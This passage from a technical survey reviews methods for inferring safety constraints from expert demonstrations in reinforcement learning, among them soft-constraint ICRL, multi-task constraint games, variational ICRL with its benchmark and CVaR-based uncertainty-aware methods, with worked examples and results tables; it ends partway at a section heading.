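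Policies that resemble the expert less get more weight in the mixture. Gaurav and colleagues first train a normalizing flow, a neural network that estimates probability densities, on the expert's state-action pairs. A pair counts as unlike the expert if its negative log-probability is more than one standard deviation above the mean for the expert's pairs. A trajectory's weight is the fraction of its steps that are unlike the expert, and a policy's weight is the average weight of its trajectories. The learner samples trajectories from past policies in proportion to the policy weights, then also applies the trajectory weights when it averages the trajectories' costs.

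The reweighting is meant to keep expert-like behaviour out of the average and so avoid the kind of conflicting updates that Peng and Billard objected to. In simple cases, the average still includes the cell that the expert enters only sometimes. Suppose episodes last ten steps and the expert's routes differ at a single step, so that the cell accounts for 2 per cent of the expert's data. Its negative log-probability is 3.9, which is above the cut-off of about 2.6, so the cell still counts as unlike the expert. The reweighting brought a minor improvement in the experiments.

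To enforce the expert's budget, the learner minimises

−Jᶜ(π_mix) + λ max(0, Jᶜ(π_E) − ε),

with λ fixed in advance instead of adjusted during training. Gaurav and colleagues tried an adjustable multiplier here, but it oscillated, and the share of demonstrations that satisfied the learned constraint started high and then fell. Of the fixed values 1.5, 15 and 150, they found 1.5 too small and used 15. The example suggests why. Set the budget at 0.1, so that the cell's cost should stop at 0.5. Beyond that point, each further unit of cost gains 1 from the nominal policy and loses 0.2λ from the expert. With λ = 1.5 the loss is only 0.3, so the cost keeps rising and the expert ends up over budget. Any λ above 5 stops it.

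### Grids, carts and robots

The simulated tests used two 7-by-7 grids, two versions of CartPole (a cart that must balance a pole) and the HalfCheetah and Ant robots from the 2021 tests. One CartPole constraint requires the cart to stay right of a line, and the other forbids pushing the cart further outwards once it is far from the centre. The robots had to stay above −1 on the track, a tighter limit than the original −3. The baselines were the hard-constraint method of Anwar and colleagues and the GAIL-style method from their paper.

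Cost error in the table is the mean squared difference between the learned cost and the true cost. Visit mismatch is the Wasserstein distance between the policy's visit frequencies and the expert's, which is roughly how far the policy's visits would have to move to match the expert's. Lower is better for both, and each figure is an average over 5 seeds.

| Task | Cost error: GAIL-style | Cost error: hard | Cost error: soft | Visit mismatch: GAIL-style | Visit mismatch: hard | Visit mismatch: soft |
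|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 1.76 | 1.73 | 0.36 |
| Grid B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 1.29 | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| CartPole, keep right | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 1.80 | 12.32 | 1.63 |
| CartPole, stay central | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 7.23 | 13.21 | 3.04 |
| Ant | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 8.02 | 9.50 | 6.84 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 14.38 | 7.50 | 10.16 |

The true costs are all 0 or 1, so a network that outputs 0.5 everywhere would have a cost error of 0.25. Several baseline results are no better than that. The soft method has the lowest cost error in every task, by a wide margin in most.

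Its lead in behaviour is less consistent. On Grid B it ties with the GAIL-style baseline. On HalfCheetah the hard-constraint method comes closer to the expert on average despite a much worse cost function, but the difference is within the standard deviations (4.97 and 7.49). Gaurav and colleagues attribute this to their forward step, which failed to find the best policy under a nearly correct cost function.

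The comparison with the hard-constraint method is also somewhat lopsided. That method ran with a budget of zero, but the carts could start inside the costly region, where every policy incurs some cost. Its poor match on CartPole therefore probably reflects the wrong kind of constraint more than poor training, which is the paper's point. Tuning may have mattered elsewhere, since Gaurav and colleagues mostly reused the settings from 2021 and concede that the method might need more careful tuning for each constraint.

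The robot tasks were easier than in 2021 in one respect, because the constraint network received only the robot's position on the track instead of its full state. Gaurav's thesis later proposes a statistical test for choosing the network's inputs.

Random slips did little harm to the learned cost. On Grid A, Gaurav and colleagues made the agent move in a random direction with some probability. The cost error was 0.08 without slips, 0.02 with slips on 10 per cent of moves, and 0.08 with slips on 50 per cent. They suggest that a few slips help because the agent sees more of the grid. However, the visit mismatch grew from 0.36 without slips to 1.29 with slips on 50 per cent of moves.

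### Highway data

Two further tests used recordings of German motorway traffic, for which nobody knows the true constraint. The first took about 100 trajectories from the HighD dataset and learned a cost that depends on a car's speed and its distance from the car in front, measured between their centres. With all three methods, the required distance grew with speed. At 72 km/h it was roughly 60 to 80 metres for all of them. At 144 km/h it was 125 to 150 metres with the soft method and 160 to 180 with the baselines. The baselines also assigned high costs to more of the situations the recorded drivers had been in, and to some very large gaps, which are very unlikely to be dangerous.

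This favours the soft method, which explicitly limits the cost of the expert's own behaviour, but the evidence is a plot, not a measurement against a known rule. A gap of three to four seconds is plausible for cautious drivers.

The second test used about 1,000 lane changes from the ExiD dataset, chosen so that no other vehicle was nearby. The cost depended on the car's distance from its target lane and its sideways speed. The soft method learned that a car far from the target lane shouldn't move away from it, while a car within about 2.5 metres may move either way. The GAIL-style method produced a blurred cost that ruled out much of what the drivers did, and the hard-constraint method found no sensible constraint. The soft method's result is reasonable, but a reward for reaching the target lane would already discourage driving away from it, so this is a weak test of whether the method can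 find an unwritten rule.

### Choosing the budget

The method learns the cost but has to be given the budget. In principle this loses no generality, because scaling the cost and the budget by the same factor leaves the constraint unchanged. Gaurav and colleagues note that this argument requires the learned cost to take arbitrary values. But their network outputs values between 0 and 1, so the cost can always be scaled down to match a smaller budget but not always scaled up to match a larger one.

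In the 20 per cent example, a budget of 0.1 is harmless because the learner gives the cell a cost of 0.5, and the best policy still enters it 20 per cent of the time. With a budget of 0.5, the cell would need a cost of 2.5, but the network's output cannot exceed 1, so the learned policy enters the cell in half of all episodes. With a budget of 1 or more, the constraint has no effect because it allows the nominal policy.

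Very small budgets also make the policy sensitive to small errors in the learned cost. With a budget of 0.01, the right cost for the cell is 0.05. If the network outputs 0 instead, the policy always enters the cell, and if it outputs 0.1, the policy enters 10 per cent of the time.

Too large a budget also makes the learned cost less accurate elsewhere. The constraint step raises costs until the expert's cost reaches the budget, so an overly large budget lets it mark cells as costly even though the expert uses them freely. When Gaurav and colleagues raised the budget on both grids from 0.99 to 2.99 and 5.99, the learned cost function marked more and more cells as costly.

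They chose a budget of 0.99 for the grids to rule out any cell with a cost of 1. This works for a single route, but the budget applies to the average cost, so a policy can enter such a cell once in 99 per cent of episodes and still satisfy it. For CartPole they searched over budgets of 30 and 50, large enough for a cart that starts in the costly region to get out of it. For the robots and the lane changes they searched over 5 and 15, and for HighD they used 0.1. In the simulated tasks they also made sure that the expert's average cost was within the chosen budget, which nobody can check for recorded drivers because their costs are unknown.

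Even a correct budget is informative only when the expert uses all of it. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that if some action would earn more than the expert's, the expert's expected cost must already have reached the limit. For soft constraints, it assumes that the expert's policy is deterministic, which excludes an expert who enters the cell at random 20 per cent of the time.

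A budget can also be too small for any policy to meet. Liu and colleagues allow for this by calling a constraint hard when the budget equals the lowest cost any trajectory can have, which need not be zero. On one grid in Gaurav's thesis, the agent sometimes starts in a costly cell, so every policy exceeds the limit on average cost, and the method struggles to recover the constraint.

The thesis also considers limits on how often an episode may go over budget. One way to impose such a limit is to tighten the bound on average cost. If the expected cost is at most ε(1 − δ), then by Markov's inequality at least a share δ of episodes cost less than ε. On the grid with costly starting cells, this makes the problem harder, because the agent already could not meet the original bound. Gaurav therefore learned a constraint on frequency directly, requiring 60 per cent of episodes to stay within budget,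 and the agent could satisfy it.

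## One constraint shared by several tasks, learned as a game

In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) avoid choosing a budget by setting it to the expert's expected cost under each candidate cost function. Suppose the network gives the cell in the 20 per cent example a cost of c. The expert's expected cost is then 0.2c, and a policy that enters the cell with probability p has an expected cost of pc. The c cancels, so the policy may enter the cell up to 20 per cent of the time for any positive c. The learner does need a good estimate of how often the expert enters the cell, and Kim and colleagues do not address errors from small samples.

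Kim and colleagues are more interested in constraints that hold across tasks. A kitchen robot shouldn't break plates, whether it is making toast or washing up. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, had already posed the problem of learning such a constraint. Their method samples trajectories that would have earned more reward than the expert's, treats them as unsafe, and solves an integer program for an unsafe region consistent with all the data. Kim and colleagues object that the method needs special solvers and a constraint of known form. They wanted one that works with neural networks and standard reinforcement learning.

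### The two players

For a single task, let D(π,c) = Jᶜ(π) − Jᶜ(π_E) be a policy's excess cost over the expert, and let F be the class of cost functions under consideration. The problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to D(π,c) ≤ 0 for every c in F.

Kim and colleagues treat constraint learning as a game between a policy player and a constraint player. The policy player looks for the highest-reward policy that costs no more than the expert's under any cost function in F. The constraint player looks for the cost function in F under which the policy's cost most exceeds the expert's.

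Up to a constant factor, the excess cost is

Σ [ρ_π(s,a) − ρ_E(s,a)] c(s,a),

where ρ_π and ρ_E are the occupancy measures of the policy and the expert. If F contains every function with values between 0 and 1, the constraint player's best choice is a cost of 1 wherever the policy goes more often than the expert and 0 everywhere else. The excess cost is then positive unless the two occupancy measures are identical. The policy player can only copy the expert, and the reward no longer matters.

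A smaller class of cost functions F gives the policy more freedom. Suppose F contains only speed limits, each assigning a cost of 1 to any step above some threshold speed. The policy must exceed any given speed no more often than the expert does, but it can differ from the expert in every other way and may get more reward. The choice of F therefore determines the balance between imitation and constraint learning.

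### What a single task leaves open

With a rich class of constraints, learning from one task usually gives a constraint that is too strict, much as in the maximum-likelihood method. An entropy term makes the policy visit every reachable state occasionally, so the constraint player gains by forbidding every state the expert didn't visit. This constraint may be useless for another task because it forbids even harmless states that the expert had no reason to visit.

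A small grid shows the problem and how a second task helps. The agent starts in A1, moves up, down, left or right, and loses 1 per move. Only A2 is really forbidden.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | start | forbidden | goal 2 | goal 1 |
| B | free | free | free | free |
| C | free | free | free | free |

The direct route to goal 1 takes three moves and crosses A2 and A3. The expert takes five moves, along row B and up from B4. So A2, A3 or both must be forbidden, but the demonstration doesn't show which. It also gives no evidence about row C, because any route through there takes at least seven moves. The constraint player marks both A2 and A3, since the nominal policy crosses both and the expert crosses neither.

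For goal 2, the expert goes along row B to B3 and then up into A3. This shows that A3 is allowed and that A2 is forbidden, since the two-move route through A2 would otherwise have been better. Any combination of free and forbidden cells in row C fits both demonstrations equally well. A learner with a rich class and an exploratory policy will still forbid the whole row, so an agent later sent to C4 won't be able to get there.

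A new task therefore rules out constraints only on the cells that its expert has some reason to enter. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) proposes choosing the start and goal of the next demonstration to reduce the remaining uncertainty, which here would mean asking for a route into row C.

An expert's habits can also make safe states look forbidden. A route to goal 1 through B3 and A3 would also have taken five moves, so the first expert's preference for B4 was arbitrary, and only the second task corrected the false ban on A3. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, warn that when an expert departs from the known objective for reasons unrelated to safety, the learned constraint also covers the safe states the expert passed up.

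Restricting F is another remedy. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) uses temporal logic formulas instead of a cost network in the same kind of game. A formula can express a rule about the order of events, such as keeping a peg in contact with a surface until it reaches the hole. The constraint player uses a genetic algorithm to search for a formula that every demonstration satisfies and that earlier policies violate as often as possible. Long formulas are penalized, which discourages listing every place the expert never went.

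### Why the game ends well for the learner

The single-task algorithm starts from an arbitrary cost function in F and repeats two steps:

1. Forward step: find the policy πᵢ that maximises reward under the current cost function cᵢ, with the expert's expected cost under cᵢ as the budget.
2. Constraint step: choose the next cost function in F to maximise the average excess cost of all the policies found so far, minus a regulariser that keeps the cost function from changing too abruptly.

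After N rounds, the algorithm returns the cost function that does best on validation data.

The constraint step is an instance of "follow the regularised leader", an online learning method. Its regret is the excess cost that the best single cost function would have achieved over all the rounds, minus the excess cost that the sequence c₁, c₂, … achieved. Let ε̄ be the average regret per round, divided by the episode length T. For a no-regret method, ε̄ goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

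The safety guarantee is that the policies' average excess cost under the true cost function c\* is at most ε̄T. Each policy πᵢ is within budget under the cost function cᵢ it was trained on, so D(πᵢ,cᵢ) is never positive. By the definition of regret, the average of D(πᵢ,c) for any fixed c in F is at most ε̄T above the average of these values. This bound applies to c\* because c\* is in F by assumption, so the guarantee holds even if the constraint player never finds c\*.

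The reward guarantee holds because the expert always meets its own budget, so the best policy within that budget earns at least as much as the expert.

Together these give the theorem that at least one of the N cost functions leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and whose true cost exceeds the expert's by at most ε̄T. With episodes of 1,000 steps and an average regret of 0.01, the excess is at most 10 units of cost.

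The theorem doesn't guarantee that any of the cost functions resembles c\*. A cost function that forbids everything the expert didn't do satisfies the theorem too. The theorem also doesn't identify the right round, and validation data can't identify it directly, because measuring true safety would require c\*. If only a policy is needed, the learner can pick one of the N policies at random for each episode, since the argument bounds their average.

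Kim and colleagues' proof allows a suboptimal expert, because it only compares the learner with the expert. Gaurav and colleagues' proof requires an optimal one. But Kim and colleagues assume that the forward step always finds the most rewarding policy within the budget. They also assume that F is convex and compact and contains c\*. Neural networks of a fixed size don't form a convex class, and training them by gradient descent carries no such regret guarantee, so the theorem applies to an idealised version of the method they ran.

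### Several tasks, one cost function

In the multi-task version, each task has its own expert, policy player and known reward, while all tasks share the same dynamics and constraint. Each round trains one policy per task, and the constraint player then chooses a single cost function using the pooled data.

Every task keeps its own Lagrange multiplier. A shortcut may be worth 10 units of reward in one task and 1 in another, so a penalty just large enough to deter the agent in the second task wouldn't deter the agent in the first.

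The expert's cost can no longer serve as the budget, because a new task has no expert. Kim and colleagues therefore set the budget to zero and consider only cost functions under which every demonstrated expert has an expected total cost of at most zero. If costs can't be negative, any state-action pair that any expert visits must have zero cost. In the grid, this is why A3 gets zero cost. The 20 per cent expert would also force the cell's cost to zero, so soft constraints can't be learned unless F includes negative costs that can offset the positive ones.

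A cost function lets the learner combine cleared cells into routes that nobody demonstrated, such as reaching A4 by way of A3. The method of Lindner and colleagues permits only mixtures of demonstrated behaviour, which Kim and colleagues criticise as potentially far from optimal on a new task.

Suppose tasks are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, the experts' average true cost is at most zero, and every cost function in F allows at least one policy. With enough tasks, one of the learned cost functions will then very likely keep the average excess cost on new tasks below (ε̄ + 3ε)T and the average reward within 2εT of the expert's. The error ε shrinks as the number of tasks grows.

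The number of tasks needed can be large. Suppose F has 1,000 members, rewards lie between −1 and 1 per step, and the guarantee may fail 5 per cent of the time. By the bound in the proof, about 530 tasks are enough to keep the reward shortfall below 0.2 per step. A tighter argument lowers this to about 100, because all the demonstrated experts satisfy every cost function the learner keeps. The safety half of the theorem, as stated, needs more tasks. Since the guarantees apply to averages, the learner can still do badly on a rare task. For example, if only one goal in a hundred lies in row C, a false ban on the whole row barely affects the average.

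Recovering c\* itself is much harder. Kim and colleagues state that the experts would determine it up to scale if there were as many distinct optimal experts as state-action pairs, each using its whole budget and none a mixture of the others. For Stocking's four-variable pendulum, that would be 37,500 experts. They must also visit every reachable pair at least occasionally, which an expert under a hard constraint never does. Even this condition looks too weak, because discounted occupancy measures must satisfy one flow equation per state, so there cannot be that many independent ones when there is more than one state. Kim and colleagues call exact recovery a "red herring" for realistic problems, since the cost matters only where an agent has some reason to go. That seems right, but only if we know roughly which tasks the agent will face.

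### From one number to a maze

The single-task experiments rewarded the simulated ant for moving forwards. One constraint limited its speed to 0.75, and another kept it on one side of a sloping line. The learner had 20 demonstrations and a linear cost function of the ant's speed or position, so it only had to find a threshold or a slope.

Kim and colleagues mainly compared their method with an adaptation of Chou and colleagues' method. The original method's sampling isn't feasible for episodes of 1,000 steps, so the adaptation searches over policies instead and estimates the constraint once. The figures below are averages over 3 seeds, with reward and true cost measured relative to the expert.

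| Constraint | Method | Error in the learned number | Reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Game, 1 round | 0.052 | −569 | −270 |
| Position | Game, 10 rounds | 0.000 | +72 | −134 |
| Position | Chou, adapted | 0.311 | −385 | +1,958 |
| Speed | Game, 1 round | 0.249 | −12 | +244 |
| Speed | Game, 10 rounds | 0.006 | +47 | +22 |
| Speed | Chou, adapted | 0.246 | +28 | +135 |

After ten rounds of the game, both learned numbers were almost exactly right. The game's policies got more reward than the expert, with a lower true cost on the position task and a slightly higher one on the speed task. Like the binary classifier that failed in the 2021 tests, the adapted baseline doesn't collect new trajectories after the policy changes. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for alternating than against Chou's original method.

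Kim and colleagues also added random noise to the expert's actions. The learner no longer recovered the constraints exactly, but its policies were as safe as the noisy expert's and earned more reward, as the theorem predicts.

The implementation departs from the theory in several ways. The constraint step is a regression with a target of 1 for the learner's data and −1 for the expert's. Each policy starts as a behaviour clone of the expert, which saves training time. The budget also starts with some slack, because a poor early cost function can otherwise set the budget so low that the policy learns nothing. This slack shrinks to zero over training.

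The multi-task test was a maze on a 10-by-10 grid, with 36 wall cells and 64 free ones. The ant could walk through the walls but incurred a cost of 1 for each step inside them. There were ten tasks, one for each goal cell in the rightmost column, and each had two starting positions. Kim and colleagues print the learned mazes cell by cell, and counting the errors gives the following:

| Training data | Free cells marked as wall (of 64) | Goals marked as wall (of 10) |
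|---|---|---|
| One task | 15 | 7 |
| Ten separate networks, averaged | 16 | 6 |
| Ten separate networks, maximum | 33 | 10 |
| Ten tasks, one network | 0 | 0 |

The network trained on all ten tasks reproduced the maze exactly at this resolution, and its policies matched the experts' reward and violations after one round. Taking the maximum over the ten networks was bound to do badly, because it forbids a cell if any one of them does. The minimum would have been a fairer baseline, since one expert's visit is enough to show that a cell is allowed, but Kim and colleagues don't report it.

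The maze result supports the argument about coverage, but the test was easier than learning to control the ant from scratch, because a planner chose the route on the 10-by-10 grid and pretrained controllers moved the ant in the four compass directions. The learner also had expert data for all ten goals, so the experiment didn't test the guarantee for new tasks.

Coverage takes more computation in larger problems. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) ran the same algorithm on a simulated car that had to avoid a single round obstacle. They stopped at about 200 tasks, each a different combination of start and goal, because the forward step has to train a full policy for every task. They attribute the remaining errors to regions the experts rarely visited.

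## A distribution over constraints: variational ICRL and its benchmark

Demonstrations are expensive for many tasks, so a learner often has only a few. It could at least estimate the uncertainty in what it infers from them. The methods so far return a single cost function, with no indication of how strongly the data support it.

In the two-path problem, where the short path returns −4 and the expert's long path −6, the maximum-likelihood value of φ on the short path is 0 after one demonstration and still 0 after ten. Bayes' rule distinguishes the two cases. It starts from a prior, the plausibility of each value of φ before any demonstrations, and multiplies it by the probability of the demonstrations under that value. For N trips along the long path this probability is

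1 / (1 + 7.39φ)ᴺ.

If all values of φ between 0 and 1 are equally plausible at the start, after one trip φ has an average of 0.33 and a 27 per cent chance of exceeding 0.5. After ten trips the average is 0.017 and the chance is about one in a million.

Statisticians call this kind of uncertainty epistemic, because more data can reduce it, whereas aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness of the environment itself. But new data reduce epistemic uncertainty only if they help distinguish between the possible constraints. In the grid from the multi-task method, more demonstrations of the first expert's route would never show whether A2, A3 or both were forbidden.

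Sampling can represent such doubts. Liu and colleagues describe a Bayesian method by Papadimitriou and colleagues that proposes sets of forbidden states and computes the probability of the demonstrations under each. In the grid, some sampled sets would include A2 and others A3. However, each proposal requires solving a decision problem, and the method works mainly for discrete states. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposed variational ICRL as a Bayesian method for continuous states and actions.

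### A Beta distribution for each state-action pair

Variational ICRL replaces the single number φ(s,a) with a distribution over its possible values. For each state-action pair, the network outputs two positive numbers, a and b, which define a Beta distribution between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to φᵃ⁻¹(1 − φ)ᵇ⁻¹, and

mean = a / (a + b), variance = ab / [(a + b)²(a + b + 1)].

Beta(1,1) and Beta(20,20) both have a mean of 0.5. Beta(1,1) is flat, with a variance of 0.083, and represents a learner with no information about the pair. Beta(20,20) has a variance of 0.006 and puts 95 per cent of its probability between about 0.35 and 0.65.

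*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* suggests interpreting φ as the fraction of people who would judge the behaviour safe. We can then be confident that φ is about 0.5 even though an action is either allowed or not. Under this interpretation, Beta(20,20) means that opinion is almost certainly divided, while Beta(1,1) means that no opinions have been collected.

### The evidence lower bound

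These distributions are supposed to approximate the posterior, the result of combining the prior with the demonstrations by Bayes' rule. The exact posterior would require an average over every possible cost function. Variational inference instead chooses a manageable family of distributions q and looks for the member closest to the posterior. It does this by maximising the evidence lower bound,

E_q[log p(D|φ)] − KL(q(φ|D) ‖ p(φ)),

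where D is the demonstrations and p(φ) is the prior. The first term is the log-likelihood that Anwar and colleagues maximise, averaged over q. The second is a penalty that grows as q moves away from the prior. The bound equals log p(D) minus the KL divergence from q to the true posterior. Since log p(D) doesn't depend on q, raising the bound moves q closer to the posterior.

For Beta distributions the penalty has an explicit formula:

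KL = log [Γ(a+b) Γ(a₀) Γ(b₀) / (Γ(a₀+b₀) Γ(a) Γ(b))] + (a − a₀)[ψ(a) − ψ(a+b)] + (b − b₀)[ψ(b) − ψ(a+b)].

Here a₀ and b₀ are the prior's parameters, Γ extends the factorial to non-integers, and ψ is the derivative of log Γ. With a flat prior, the penalty is 0 for Beta(1,1) and 1.13 for Beta(20,20), so the penalty grows with certainty even when the mean stays the same. With a prior such as Beta(9,1), whose mean is 0.9, the penalty also pulls φ towards 1, as the sparsity penalty did in the 2021 method. The paper presents the KL term as an extension of that sparsity penalty that also controls the variance. How much the network forbids therefore depends on a₀ and b₀. The paper doesn't print their values and refers readers to its code.

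### From a distribution to a cost

The forward step needs a single number, so the learner draws a value of φ from the distribution and uses 1 − φ as the cost. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* attributes the method's good results to this sampling, which makes the agent cautious because it has to satisfy all the sampled constraints.

This explanation is doubtful if the forward step limits the expected total cost. The expected cost at each step is 1 minus the mean of φ, so Beta(1,1) and Beta(20,20) both give 0.5. Sampling makes the cost noisier where the learner is unsure, but no higher on average. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* similarly criticizes the earlier Bayesian methods because they end up using only the mean constraint. An agent that avoids whatever it is unsure about would need a cost based on the low end of the distribution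 of φ. The benchmark's appendix plots a variant labelled "VaR", presumably for "value at risk", which may do this.

### What the spread measures

A posterior should narrow as evidence accumulates, as it did in the two-path problem. There is only one prior, so the KL penalty should count once, while the log-likelihood grows with every demonstration. Variational ICRL instead approximates the penalty by summing it over the state-action pairs in the data, which makes it easy to compute on small batches but also makes it grow with the dataset.

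Suppose the data contain one policy trip along the short path per demonstration. Going from one demonstration to ten then multiplies both the log-likelihood and the penalty by ten, so the best values of a and b don't change, and the average φ stays at about a third when it should fall to 0.017. If the sum covers only the expert's pairs, the short path has no penalty, and even one demonstration makes the best distribution collapse onto 0. In both cases the spread doesn't reflect the number of demonstrations.

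The distributions for different pairs are also independent. If bans on A2, on A3 and on both are equally likely, then each cell is forbidden with probability 2/3. Sampling the cells separately leaves both open one time in nine, although the demonstration rules out that case. For pairs outside the data, no penalty pulls a and b towards the prior, so the network can extrapolate a confident answer without evidence.

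So this distribution is closer to a learned amount of noise with a regulariser than to a posterior in the usual sense. It may still help training, but only experiments can show whether it does.

### The benchmark

Earlier papers had mostly designed their own test tasks, which made their results hard to compare. The benchmark provides a common set of tasks with ready-made demonstrations.

Five tasks limit the position of a robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The half-cheetah and the ant keep their limit of −3 from the 2021 tests, a two-legged walker has the same limit, and a swimmer has to stay below 0.5. As before, the robots can move more easily towards the forbidden region than away from it. The fifth robot is a cart that balances a pole. It earns a reward of 0.1 per step to the right of the centre and 1 per step to the left of −0.01, but must not go left of −0.015, so it can only earn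 the higher reward legally in a strip 0.005 wide.

Two more tasks place a simulated car in motorway traffic from the HighD dataset, which is divided into 3,041 scenes. The car has to reach its destination in time without leaving the road or hitting another vehicle. One task limits its speed to 40 m/s (144 km/h), and the other requires it to stay at least 20 metres from other cars.

The researchers chose these limits themselves after more realistic ones had failed. In many scenes, the car already exceeded a speed limit of 35 m/s at the start. The recommended two-second gap would be about 60 metres at typical speeds, but even an agent that knew this constraint kept driving off the road to maintain the distance.

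For each task, the researchers trained an expert on the true constraint, using PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. They used this expert's runs as demonstrations, rather than the recorded drivers' trajectories, and discarded every run in which it broke the constraint.

The benchmark compares variational ICRL with the maximum-likelihood method of Anwar and colleagues, the GAIL-style method and a binary classifier. This classifier is retrained as the policy changes, unlike the one that failed in the 2021 tests. The two metrics are the violation rate, which is the share of runs that break the true constraint, and the feasible reward, which is the reward the agent collects before its first violation. As in the 2021 tests, both metrics evaluate the policy rather than the learned cost.

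### Where variational ICRL wins and loses

The table gives the average feasible reward, with the violation rate in brackets. The researchers used five training seeds for the robots and three for the motorway.

| Task | GAIL-style | Classifier | Maximum likelihood | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 3,478 (0%) | 870 (47%) | 3,025 (40%) | 3,806 (0%) |
| Ant | 7,214 (0%) | 11,956 (0%) | 8,546 (0%) | 13,670 (2%) |
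| Pendulum | 0.85 (100%) | 5.73 (58%) | 1.02 (73%) | 6.64 (39%) |
| Walker | 28 (0%) | 49 (0%) | 127 (19%) | 93 (7%) |
| Swimmer | 578 (42%) | 142 (84%) | 64 (88%) | 191 (59%) |
| Motorway, speed | −19.1 (14%) | −0.3 (33%) | 1.0 (31%) | −0.9 (24%) |
| Motorway, distance | −17.0 (19%) | 3.8 (33%) | 2.2 (41%) | 4.6 (31%) |

Variational ICRL had the highest feasible reward in four of the seven tasks. It had the lowest violation rate only on the pendulum and, tied with the GAIL-style method, on the half-cheetah. On the walker, maximum likelihood earned more reward than variational ICRL but broke the constraint more often. On the swimmer, the GAIL-style method earned three times as much reward as variational ICRL, with fewer violations. The GAIL-style method also had the fewest violations on the motorway, but it drove off the road far more often than the other methods, which probably left it less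 time to break the other rules.

Some of the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. The variational method's reward on the walker was 93 with a standard deviation of 94, and on the motorway the standard deviations were around 11 for every method except the GAIL-style one. The paper tests for significance by comparing 100 runs of models trained with a single seed, then averaging the p-values over seeds. Such a test can show that two particular policies differ, but not that the ranking would hold after retraining.

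Variational ICRL also performed poorly in absolute terms, breaking a simple threshold in 24 to 59 per cent of runs on four of the seven tasks. The learned cost may not be the only cause, since the researchers warn that Lagrangian training can fail to reproduce the expert's behaviour even when the cost is correct.

The researchers looked at the learned constraints directly on four 7-by-7 grids. Variational ICRL, maximum likelihood and the classifier mostly matched the expert's behaviour, but the constraints they learned differed considerably from the true ones and were usually too large. The researchers conclude that the regularisers in the maximum-likelihood and variational methods had only a limited effect.

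### Violations, noise and two constraints at once

To test the methods on imperfect experts, the researchers added random actions while recording demonstrations, so that 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the trajectories contained a violation. All the methods got worse as this share grew, and the GAIL-style method and the classifier declined the most. Maximum likelihood was the most robust, although its performance also dropped sharply at 80 per cent. It was more robust than the variational method, even though a distribution over φ could represent uncertainty about a pair that the expert visits only by mistake.

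A second test added Gaussian noise to the robots' movements. The methods generally tolerated the noise until its standard deviation reached about 0.1. With moderate noise, maximum likelihood and the classifier in some cases broke the constraint less often than before, which the researchers attribute to stricter learned constraints.

When the car had to obey the speed and distance limits together, its reward fell considerably but its violation rates hardly changed. The researchers acknowledge that the true constraints in the benchmark are mainly linear. The difficulty is finding the right input among dozens and then the right threshold, so the benchmark provides little evidence about constraints with a complicated shape.

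### Guarding against bad luck

Variational ICRL addresses only epistemic uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Liu (2024) added protection against random outcomes. Their forward step limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst runs, instead of the average cost of all runs. Suppose a route costs nothing in nine runs out of ten and 10 in the tenth. Its average cost is 1, but the average over the worst quarter of runs is 4. With a budget of 2, the route satisfies a constraint on average cost but violates one on CVaR. To estimate CVaR, a network predicts 64 quantiles of the total future cost instead of only its mean.

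Xu and Liu estimate epistemic uncertainty by switching off random units in the constraint network and measuring how much the resulting copies disagree. To reduce this disagreement, they train one generative model on the expert's trajectories and another on the policy's. They then use the generated trajectories as extra data in the constraint step, labelling those from the first model as allowed and those from the second as forbidden.

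In one grid, this method avoided several unnecessary bans that maximum likelihood had learned. But the labels are guesses, because nobody has checked whether an expert-like trajectory that the expert never took is allowed. The extra data can make the copies agree without adding evidence about the constraint.

Xu and Liu tested the method on the benchmark's robots, using four seeds and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The table again shows feasible reward, with the violation rate in brackets.

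| Task | Maximum likelihood | Variational | Uncertainty-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 343 (67%) | 615 (57%) | 1,714 (7%) |
| Ant | 965 (52%) | 642 (37%) | 1,314 (42%) |
| Walker | 167 (0%) | 92 (0%) | 400 (0%) |
| Swimmer | 91 (90%) | 106 (88%) | 177 (86%) |
| Pendulum | 0.14 (93%) | 0.14 (91%) | 0.26 (52%) |

The uncertainty-aware method achieved the highest reward on all five robots. On the ant, it violated the constraint slightly more often than variational ICRL, but the difference is well within the standard deviations of 17 points. The variational method never violated the half-cheetah's constraint in the original benchmark, but here it did so in 57 per cent of runs. Noise is the most obvious explanation, though the two papers also used constraint networks of different sizes.

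Violations fell sharply only on the half-cheetah and the pendulum, the two tasks where Xu and Liu averaged over the worst quarter of runs. On the other three they set the share to 95 per cent, which by their formula includes nearly every run and so comes close to an ordinary constraint. Five tasks are too few to be sure, but the pattern suggests that CVaR reduced violations more than the generated data did.

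In a separate experiment, Xu and Liu gave the agents the true constraint. In most cases the CVaR version still broke the constraint less often than a version that limited the average cost, although it was sometimes too cautious to collect much reward. Part of the method's advantage therefore comes from a more cautious policy rather than a better estimate of the constraint.

On three grids where 1 per cent of moves were random, the new method's violation rates were 13, 9 and 34 per cent, against 35, 33 and 45 per cent for variational ICRL. The classifier collected slightly more reward on the second grid.

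### Choosing a confidence level

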